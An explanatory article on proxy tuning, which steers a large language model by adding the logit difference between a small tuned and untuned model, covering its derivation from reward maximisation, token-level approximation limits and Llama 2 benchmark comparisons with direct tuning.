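# Proxy tuning: steering a large language model with the logits of small ones, and how the weights are set

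## What are logits, and what happens when two models' logits are added?

Proxy tuning changes what a large language model writes without changing the model itself. It uses a small model that has been trained further for the desired behaviour. At each step of the writing, the models produce scores called logits. The method subtracts the small model's logits before that further training from its logits afterwards, and adds the difference to the large model's logits. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for cases where training the large model costs too much, or where its owner keeps its inner workings private.

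### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, and the model assigns each one a probability of coming next, given the text so far. For example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" is likely and "of" is not (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

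A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. Where the cuts fall can greatly change a model's predictions. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the small model OLMo2-1B. Its tokenizer turns "Hello wor" into two tokens, numbers 9906 and 4191 in the vocabulary, but it has a single token for " world". After "Hello" the model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03. After "Hello wor" it gives the missing "ld" only about 0.0005, because the token " wor" was never followed by "ld" in its training. Each score belongs to an entry in one particular vocabulary, so adding two models' scores directly makes sense only if a given entry, such as 4191, is the same token in both.

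For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a logit, a real number that can be negative and has no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four tokens, "all", "the", "your" and "that", whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and dividing each by their total of about 7.5 gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

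Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If all four logits go up by 10, each exponential grows by a factor of e¹⁰, the total grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "All" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", so "All" is e^0.3, or 1.35, times as probable. The logarithms of the probabilities are also a valid set of logits, since they differ from the originals by a constant. Papers in this area switch between the two freely.

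Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling the four above raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Engineers control this effect with a setting called temperature, a number they divide every logit by before the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly.

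A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The vocabulary contains many tokens that don't fit the context, and although each is very improbable, together they are drawn often enough to spoil sentences. It is therefore common to exclude the least probable tokens before sampling, by keeping only the k most probable (top-k sampling) or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 0.9 (nucleus sampling). The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

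### Pretraining, tuning and private weights

The logits depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. Most of these are called weights. In pretraining, the network processes enormous amounts of text, largely from the web. At each position, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that number smaller. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

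Pretraining yields a model that continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further, or tune it, to follow them better. They use examples of instructions with good responses, then pairs of responses in which people or another model chose the better one, and more recently problems with checkable answers. They may also tune a model for a single subject or task, such as medicine or arithmetic word problems. All of this is direct tuning, meaning that it changes the model's own parameters.

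Tuning a large model directly is expensive because it has so many parameters. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, and training also needs room for a correction to each one. The best known of the cheaper techniques, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains only a small set of parameters. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* rates LoRA as more economical and less demanding of data, but full tuning as having higher potential quality. Liu and colleagues point out that these cheaper techniques still require access to the inside of the model.

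Outsiders have no such access to many leading models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can tune it. The maker of a closed-weight model lets people use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface, so outsiders can have it tuned only if the owner sells tuning as a service. Google Cloud sells this service for some of its closed Gemini models. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never tuned a model there lost the option on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

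### Adding multiplies, subtracting divides

Suppose two models share a vocabulary of two tokens, "true" and "false". Model A gives them logits of 1.099 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, or odds of 3 to 1. Model B gives them logits of 1.386 and 0, so its odds are 4 to 1. Adding the logits token by token gives 2.485 and 0. Because exp(x + y) equals exp(x) times exp(y), this multiplies the odds, and 3 times 4 gives 12 to 1. Subtracting B's logits from A's divides the odds.

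| | "true" | "false" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| A plus B | 0.92 | 0.08 | 12 to 1 |
| A minus B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 3 to 4 |

The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. Adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities for each token, subtracting the logits divides the probabilities, and the softmax rescales the results to sum to 1.

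In the last row of the table, "false" comes out ahead after subtraction even though both models favour "true", because B favours "true" more strongly than A does. Subtraction cancels what the models have in common and keeps their differences, which makes it both useful and risky.

Statisticians call a distribution made by multiplying other distributions a product of experts, a term from Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 work. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) explains that an outcome can be probable only if all the experts agree, and that any single expert can nearly rule it out by giving it a tiny probability. If model B gave "true" a probability of 0.001, the product would give it about 0.003, even though A gives it 0.75. Averaging the probabilities, as a mixture of experts does, would give about 0.38. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that products can also be much sharper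 than mixtures. In the table, the product gives "true" 0.92, which is higher than either model's own probability, while an average would give 0.775.

Division has the opposite problem, because subtracting B's logits greatly boosts any token to which B gives almost no probability, even if A gives it very little too.

To say how far such an operation has moved a distribution, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

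KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

or in words, the average of the log-ratio between the two, weighted by P. Let P be the "A minus B" row and Q be model A. The sum is 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.75) + 0.57 × ln(0.57/0.25), which comes to −0.24 + 0.47, or about 0.23. The "A plus B" row lies closer to A, at about 0.10. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q usually changes the answer, here from 0.23 to 0.21.

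### DExperts

Researchers were combining logits in this way before proxy tuning. Liu and colleagues mention a brief attempt in a 2019 paper on machine translation, and they take their equation from a method of 2021 that shares its first author, Alisa Liu. Its purpose was to control attributes of a text, such as toxicity or sentiment. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three models: a pretrained one whose output they wanted to steer, an "expert" tuned on text with the desired attribute, and an "anti-expert" tuned on text with the undesired one. They computed

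softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the pretrained model, the expert and the anti-expert. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is the shift, and the shift weight α sets its strength. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the pretrained model's figure for each token by the ratio of the expert's to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. Say the pretrained model puts a hostile word at 3 to 1 over a harmless one, the expert at 1 to 1 and the anti-expert at 4 to 1. With α = 1 the odds drop to 3 to 4, and with α = 2 to 3 to 16. (In proxy tuning, the anti-expert is simply the small model before tuning.)

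The toxicity experiments steered OpenAI's GPT-2 Large with α = 2. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 online comments that at least half the annotators marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator marked as toxic. In the test, the model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an automatic classifier scored them for toxicity. Without steering, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. This fell to 12.8% when the expert and anti-expert were as large as the model they steered, and to 11.8% when they were the smallest size of GPT-2. The small pair reduced toxicity just as well but lowered the quality of the text somewhat more. Perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 25 to 32 with the large pair and to 38 with the small one.

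Two variants suggest that the ratio matters more than either model alone. Generating text with only the non-toxic expert hardly reduced toxicity, which was 46%. Using the toxic anti-expert without an expert brought toxicity down to 19%, but perplexity rose to 52. Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that both tuned models had learned the style of online comments, which largely cancels in the ratio and leaves the difference in toxicity.

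Human judges saw a smaller effect. They compared single continuations of 120 prompts, and rated the steered text less toxic 10% more often than they rated GPT-2's text less toxic. Part of the gap must come from the measure, since the classifier-based score counts a prompt as toxic if any of 25 continuations is toxic, while the judges saw only one drawn at random. But the classifier is also far from reliable, as the paper stresses. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a closed model whose interface revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

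One precaution was to remove the least likely tokens from the pretrained model's distribution before adding the shift, so that the expert and anti-expert could reorder the remaining tokens but not bring back those removed.

### Contrastive decoding

Proxy tuning's other predecessor is *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which involves no tuning. It aims to improve long passages of open-ended text, where greedy decoding repeats itself and sampling drifts off the subject. Small models have these faults more severely than large ones, so the method scores each token by the large model's log-probability minus the small model's, and searches for text with a high total score. The paper calls the large model the "expert" and the small one the "amateur", but "expert" has a different meaning in DExperts and proxy tuning. In one example, the large model favours repeating "Hawaii"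 and "Honolulu" and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. After the subtraction, "1961" is strongly preferred.

Plain subtraction, however, can give the highest score to a nonsense token. In the same example, "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one, but the ratio between them, around 40,000, is the highest of any token. Subtraction can also rank obvious continuations too low. After "unic", the piece that completes "unicorn" has a probability near 0.99 under both models, so the difference is almost nil and worse continuations score higher. Li and colleagues deal with both problems by keeping only tokens that have at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. When the large model gives one token nearly all the probability, only that token remains and the subtraction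 has no effect.

They tested the method on news, Wikipedia and stories with pairs such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which have 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Human raters judging coherence preferred its passages 2.6 times as often as those from nucleus sampling. The method's vocabulary was a little less varied in some settings. A wider size gap between the two models generally gave better results, but quality fell when the small model was just a table of word-sequence counts. Such a model makes so many errors of its own that subtracting them no longer picks out the large model's faults.

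## How does proxy tuning choose the next token, and what justifies the formula?

Proxy tuning runs three language models at each decoding step: the large model, a small tuned model called the expert, and the same small model before tuning, called the anti-expert.

1. All three models read the same text, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far.
2. Each model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
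3. For each token, the program subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's. The result is the shift.
4. The program adds the shift to the large model's logits and applies softmax to the sums.
5. A decoding method, such as greedy decoding or sampling, picks one token from the resulting probabilities. The program appends it to the text that all three models read at the next step.

Liu and colleagues write the resulting probabilities as

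softmax(z + z⁺ − z⁻)

This is the DExperts formula, with the same symbols and a shift weight α of 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| | Logits | Probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5, 24.5, 9.0 |
| Expert | 1, 2.5, 0 | 17.1, 76.6, 6.3 |
| Anti-expert | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 62.9, 23.1, 14.0 |
| Shift | −0.5, 2, 0 | |
| Large model plus shift | 1.5, 3, 0 | 17.5, 78.6, 3.9 |

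On its own, the large model gives the highest probability to the first token. Tuning lowered the small model's logit for that token by 0.5 and raised its logit for the second by 2. Applying the same changes to the large model's logits raises its probability for the second token from about 24% to 79%, so greedy decoding picks that token. The third token's logit stays at 0, but its probability falls from 9% to 4% because the exponentials of the other two logits now have a larger sum.

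Liu and colleagues illustrate the step with real logits from Meta's Llama 2 models. The question is "Who really caused 9/11?", and the answer so far is "9/11 was really the doing of". The candidates for the next token include "Bush", which would continue a conspiracy theory, and the first pieces of "extremists" and "terrorists", which would continue a truthful answer. The untuned large model, with 13 billion parameters, gives substantial scores to both kinds of token. The untuned small model favours the conspiracy theory and the tuned one favours the truth, so the shift moves the large model towards a truthful answer.

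Proxy tuning leaves out the filter that DExperts applies to unlikely tokens, so a large enough shift can make almost any token the most likely. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues tuned the expert on arithmetic problems whose solutions always put four hash signs before the final answer. The large models had not been tuned on this format, but with the shift added they used it in more than 99.7% of their responses.

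### Two ways to group the sum

The order of addition doesn't matter, so the same sum has two readings:

z + (z⁺ − z⁻) = z⁺ + (z − z⁻)

On the left, a large model receives the change that tuning made to a small one. On the right, a small tuned model receives the difference between large-scale and small-scale pretraining. Liu and colleagues point out that contrastive decoding uses the same difference, which is applied here to a tuned model.

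Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrived at the same formula at about the same time. They call the general method emulated fine-tuning, and its use with a large untuned model "up-scaling". In their example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives high probability only to places, but does not single out the right city. The small untuned model spreads its probability over the year of birth and two cities. The large untuned model favours correct facts, but these include the year, which does not answer the question. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small tuned model's probabilities to the small untuned model's removes the year and leaves the correct city as the most probable answer.

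In the right-hand grouping, z − z⁻ is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the three-token example, so the large model's extra pretraining favours the first two tokens equally over the third and doesn't affect the choice between them. The final odds of 4.5 to 1 for the second token over the first are therefore the expert's odds. The formula mostly reproduces the small expert's distribution here, since the expert alone would have given the second token 77% instead of 79%. In general, the output is the expert's distribution if the large model and the anti-expert have the same logits, and the large model's distribution if the expert and the anti-expert do.

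Liu and colleagues use this grouping to explain why proxy tuning usually did no better than the small expert alone on programming tasks. They suspect that more pretraining on general text adds little once a model has been trained for a particular domain.

The difference z − z⁻ corresponds to the ratio of the large model's probability to the anti-expert's. As in contrastive decoding, this ratio can be huge for tokens that both models consider very unlikely. As a safeguard, Mitchell and colleagues tried setting the ratio to 1 for all tokens outside the smallest set that held a chosen share, such as 95%, of the expert's probability. This made little difference. GPT-4 counted 0.300 factual errors per response without the safeguard, 0.289 with the 95% cutoff, and about 0.35 with cutoffs of 90% and 80%. Helpfulness scores stayed between 66.8 and 67.2 throughout.

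### Tuning as reward maximisation

The groupings describe what the sum does, but not why the difference between two small models' logits should be added to a large model's logits. Mitchell and colleagues derive the formula from a theory of what tuning is.

In this theory, a reward function r(x, y) gives a number to each response y to a prompt x, with higher numbers for better responses. Tuning seeks a model whose responses earn a high reward on average, but it also penalises the model for moving away from the untuned one, which serves as the reference. With p₀ for the reference model's distribution over responses and q for the tuned model's, tuning maximises

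average of r(x, y) under q − β × KL(q‖p₀)

The constant β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Without this penalty, the best solution would give all the probability to the single highest-scoring response, regardless of its probability under the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution, which was known well before proxy tuning:

q*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

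Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why q* is the best choice, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β ln(q*/p₀) + β ln Z, and put that into the objective. Everything then reduces to

β ln Z(x) − β × KL(q‖q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum.

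Suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, the second response's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling, and ends up at 0.65. With β = 2, it is multiplied by only e and ends up at 0.40.

The same equation also works in reverse. Given a tuned model and its reference, one can calculate a reward for which the tuned model is the exact solution:

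r(x, y) = β ln(q(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

Researchers call this the implicit reward. It leaves out the term β ln Z(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are ln(0.35/0.80) = −0.82 and ln(0.65/0.20) = 1.18. They are exactly 2 apart, as are the original rewards of 0 and 2.

Any tuned model has an implicit reward, even one that learned only by imitating examples. The theory therefore applies widely, but the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that it expresses what the developers wanted. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM* that actual training may omit the penalty or stop short of the optimum. The implicit reward then describes the model that training produced, and it can differ from the reward the developers used.

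The final step is to take the small pair's implicit reward and use the large model as the reference. Writing p, p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the large model, the expert and the anti-expert, the solution becomes

p(y | x) × p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x), divided by the sum of this product over all responses

Taking logarithms turns the product into ln p + ln p⁺ − ln p⁻, which has the same form as the proxy tuning equation. The constant β cancels because the implicit reward is multiplied by it and the solution divides by it. This assumes that the penalty is equally strong for both model sizes. A shift weight α other than 1 would correspond to penalties of different strengths.

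The derivation explains the formula's structure, including why the anti-expert's weight is exactly −1. The expert's probabilities reflect both its pretraining and its tuning. Dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities removes the effect of that pretraining, so that the large model's pretraining can take its place.

The argument does not depend on text. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies it to flow models, which generate images and other data by gradually transforming random noise. A small model before and after tuning again supplies the implicit reward for a larger model of the same family. At each stage, the larger model is guided by its own term plus the difference between the two small models' terms.

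### Does a small model's reward suit a large one?

The weak point in the derivation is the change of reference model. The implicit reward reproduces the expert exactly when applied to the small model, by definition. But when applied to the large model, it reproduces direct tuning only if direct tuning would have changed the large model's logits by the same amounts as the small model's, apart from a constant at each position, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

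Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, tested how closely it holds in Qwen2.5 models that reinforcement learning had tuned to solve mathematical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so in this case tuning really was a form of reward maximisation. To measure how much the tuning had changed, they first fed text written by tuned models to untuned ones, one token at a time, and checked whether the untuned model's top choice was the token that came next. The two matched about 95 to 96% of the time for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Many of the exceptions were tokens that begin a check or a change of approach, such as "instead". On this evidence, the small model's shift needs to be right mainly at a few decisive positions.

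Next, they computed the shift for each model size along 50 solutions written by the tuned 32-billion model. They compared these shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The formula recovered more of direct tuning's improvement when the small model's shift was more similar to the large model's own. On average over six sets of problems, a 14-billion pair recovered 85% of the improvement for the 32-billion model. A 7-billion pair recovered 84% for the 14-billion model, but only 63% for the 32-billion model.

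This supports the assumption for models of similar size and suggests that it weakens as the gap widens. But the comparison covers only a few pairs within one family. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the shifts, so a shift could have the right direction but be much too strong or too weak.

A steered model can get good results without choosing the same tokens as a directly tuned one. When Ouyang and colleagues fed the tuned 32-billion-parameter model's text to the steered model, the steered model's top choice matched the tuned model's 96.4% of the time, up from 95.2% without steering. Steering therefore removed only about a quarter of the disagreements.

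*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that implicit rewards carry over well. It compares them with explicit reward models, which add a small output layer to a language model to produce a single score. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same pairs of better and worse responses, starting from the same six language models, and tested how often each ranked a new pair correctly. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit rewards' reliance on particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not change the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning, or may even lower it.

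Proxy tuning may have this problem too, because the small pair has to score text that a larger model helped write, and the wording may be unlike the expert's training examples. This connection is an inference, since Razin and colleagues tested the ranking of complete responses, not the steering of single tokens. When they changed the subject to mathematics and code instead of changing the wording, implicit rewards did at least as well as explicit ones.

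Another of their experiments supports the method. They trained a model with about a billion parameters to tell whether a route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route than for an incorrect one in 99.3% of test cases, though the model could not write a single correct route itself. A small pair's ratio can therefore contain information that the small expert cannot use. In principle, a larger model could benefit from this information if it gives good responses a reasonable probability.

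### Single tokens and whole responses

The derivation also concerns complete responses, while proxy tuning works one token at a time. The exact solution multiplies the three models' probabilities for each whole response and divides by the sum of these products over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula at each position and rescale over the vocabulary, which they describe as an approximation. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses "locally normalised" for a model that rescales at every step and "globally normalised" for one that scores whole strings and rescales once.

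The two can give different results even for a two-word response. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the only possible responses are "It's Canberra", "It's Sydney" and "Not sure". All three models begin with "It's" 40% of the time and "Not" 60% of the time, and "Not" is always followed by "sure". They differ only in the probability that "Canberra" follows "It's", which is 0.9 for the large model, 0.5 for the expert and 0.1 for the anti-expert.

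| Response | Large model | Anti-expert | Expert | Product p × p⁺ / p⁻ | Whole-response result | Token-by-token result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.743 | 0.395 |
| It's Sydney | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Not sure | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.248 | 0.600 |

When proxy tuning is applied token by token, the shift for the first word is zero because the expert and anti-expert assign it the same probabilities. "Not" therefore keeps its 60% probability, and greedy decoding produces "Not sure". Under the exact solution, however, the most likely response is "It's Canberra", at 74%.

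The difference comes from the rescaling. After "It's", the products for the two cities are 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = 4.5 and 0.1 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.06, which add up to about 4.56. After "Not", the only product is 1. The softmax divides each set by its own total, which discards the information that "It's" leads to a much better set of continuations. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, a response's whole-response probability is exactly its token-by-token probability multiplied by the totals at all its positions and divided by one overall constant. For "It's Canberra", that is 0.395 × 4.56/2.42, or 0.743.

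*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes the exact solution in terms of value, which is the reward expected to follow from the text written so far, after allowing for the penalty. The best probability for a token depends on its immediate reward and on the value of the text it creates. An optimally tuned model's probabilities already include this value, so the small pair's shift accounts for later text, but only for the text the small model would write. In the example, the untuned small model usually continues "It's" with the wrong city, so optimal tuning wouldn't make it start that way more often. The large model usually continues with the right city, so "It's" would be a much better start for it, but a shift computed from the small models can't reflect that.

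If the large model and the anti-expert (the small untuned model) were identical, the total at every position would be exactly 1, and the two calculations would agree. They can disagree only where the large model differs from the anti-expert, and those differences are the reason for using a large model.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show the problem in a real model, though without any subtraction. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to find names that fit both. Compared with the whole-string product, the token-by-token product gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is likely after either prompt, and it has already been chosen by the time the phrase turns out to be a poor answer to both. As a check, they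 scored 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string probabilities correlated with those scores at 0.96, and the token-by-token probabilities at 0.09.

Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several versions of a text in parallel. It weights each version using the totals that ordinary decoding discards, and occasionally drops versions with low weights and copies those with high ones. As the number of versions grows, the results approach the exact distribution. When they multiplied the probabilities from two models or two prompts, closer approximations mostly came with more correct answers. They did not test a formula that divides by a model's probabilities, as proxy tuning does.

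A measurement by Hamidieh and colleagues gives less cause for concern. They tuned copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters for different rewards, such as formal wording or a varied vocabulary. They then combined the logits of two, four or eight copies and compared the output with that of a model tuned directly on the combined reward. For each of 16 prompts, they drew 64 responses token by token and reweighted them by their totals to approximate the whole-response distribution. The KL divergence between the two distributions ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 per response and was larger with more copies, but the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the token-by-token version was closer to the directly tuned model than the whole-response version was.

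One possible reason is that an implicit reward only approximates the intended one, so following it more exactly may not improve the result. But all of these copies came from the same base model, which also served as the reference. Their discrepancy came from mixing several experts, whereas proxy tuning's comes from the difference in size between the large model and the anti-expert, which the experiment did not include.

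## How close does proxy tuning come to tuning the large model itself?

Proxy tuning stands in for direct tuning, so the obvious test is to tune a copy of the large model directly and compare the two. Liu and colleagues express the result as the gap closed, which is the improvement from proxy tuning divided by the improvement from direct tuning:

gap closed = (proxy-tuned score − untuned score) / (directly tuned score − untuned score)

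If the large model scores 20% untuned, 50% with proxy tuning and 60% with direct tuning, proxy tuning has closed 75% of the gap (30 of 40 points). A figure above 100% means proxy tuning beat direct tuning.

### Instruction tuning with Llama 2

Meta released each size of Llama 2 both as a pretrained model and as a chat model tuned to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter chat model as the expert and the pretrained model of the same size as the anti-expert. They used this pair to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter pretrained models and compared the results with Meta's chat models of those sizes.

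The comparison uses five tests. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and the score is how often GPT-4 rates the response above one from an older OpenAI model. GSM consists of arithmetic word problems. ToxiGen prompts a model with hateful statements about a group of people, and the score is how often a classifier labels the continuation toxic, so lower is better. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and it supplies two of the tests. One is multiple choice, and the other asks for an open answer, which counts only if two classifiers label it both true and informative.

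| Test (scores in %) | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Gap closed | 7B expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 82.5 |
| GSM | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 23.0 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 55.9 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 81.3 |

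Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap on average, though the scores in the table work out to 87%. The figure ranged from 53% on arithmetic to 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average was 91%, ranging from 77% on arithmetic to 105% on open-ended TruthfulQA.

The untuned models score very low, which makes the share of the gap that proxy tuning closes look large. Pretrained models usually need careful prompting, often with a few worked examples, but Liu and colleagues left examples out because the chat models handled them badly. Much of the improvement comes from getting the model to attempt problems at all. In one GSM problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The untuned 13-billion-parameter model answers "$16". With proxy tuning, it works through the subtractions,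 finds nine eggs left and answers $18.

The small expert, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, closes 76% of the gap on average by itself. A stricter measure is how much of the remaining distance, from the expert's score to that of the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model, proxy tuning covers. It covers 70% on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM's arithmetic problems and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Proxy tuning improved on the expert in every case but one, where the difference was 0.1 points on ToxiGen.

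### Why the proxy-tuned models were more truthful

On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Similar shares of their answers were informative, 92.8% and 93.8% respectively. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning overwrites some of what a model learned in pretraining, while proxy tuning does not change the model's weights.

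The multiple-choice results don't fit this explanation well. If direct tuning had damaged the model's knowledge, the tuned model should have done badly there too, but it scored 68.3%, compared with 59.2% for proxy tuning. Larger chat models also didn't seem to do better on the open-ended test. The combined score for true and informative answers was 81.3% for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which served as the small expert, 80.4% for the 13-billion one and 79.6% for the 70-billion one. Proxy tuning could therefore beat the directly tuned large model without improving on the expert.

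A simpler possibility is that the small chat model is more cautious and proxy tuning transfers this caution to the large model. Outright refusals can explain only a little of the difference, because they would count as uninformative. But answers that reject a false premise are both true and informative, and proxy tuning makes the wording of such answers much more likely.

The chat models received a message asking them to be honest and safe, which greatly improved their results on TruthfulQA. The untuned models did not receive it, so the shift includes the effect of the message as well as that of tuning. The comparison with direct tuning is still fair, since the directly tuned models received the message too.

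### Which tokens change

Liu and colleagues also examined which tokens proxy tuning affects most. For each token that the proxy-tuned 13-billion model chose, they calculated how much more probable it was than under the untuned model. In GSM equations, the average increase was 0.131 on the left side, such as "16 − 3", where the model must choose what to calculate, and 0.056 on the right side, where only one value is correct.

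On TruthfulQA, the tokens that gained the most probability appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style rather than knowledge. The equations are better evidence for this than the TruthfulQA list, which covers only tokens that occurred at least 100 times and so leaves out most of the names and dates that a factual answer might depend on.

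Proxy tuning changed the most probable token at 13.5% of positions in GSM, about 18% in AlpacaFarm and TruthfulQA, and 25% in ToxiGen. The changes were most frequent at the start of a response, but steering only the first few tokens had limited success because the untuned model tended to fall back into endless repetition once the steering stopped.

### Code and single tasks

Liu and colleagues then tried experts with narrower training. For programming they used Code Llama Python, which Meta had made by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on code and then on Python. They tuned Llama 2 themselves for trivia questions, on about 88,000 examples from TriviaQA, and for arithmetic, on 7,500 from GSM. The programming tests were CodexEval, which consists of short Python functions to write, and DS-1000, which consists of data-science problems. The scores on both tests estimate how often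 at least one of ten sampled solutions works.

| Test and size of the large model (scores in %) | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned | Gap closed | 7B expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval, 13B | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | 68.9 |
| CodexEval, 70B | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 68.9 |
| DS-1000, 13B | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% | 53.6 |
| DS-1000, 70B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | 53.6 |
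| TriviaQA, 13B | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% | 55.8 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 55.8 |
| GSM, 13B | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 84% | 40.6 |
| GSM, 70B | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 40.6 |

The small expert alone did better than the combination in three of the four programming comparisons. In the fourth, on CodexEval, the combination with the 70-billion-parameter model was ahead by less than two points, or about three of the 164 problems, which hardly justifies running the large model alongside the expert.

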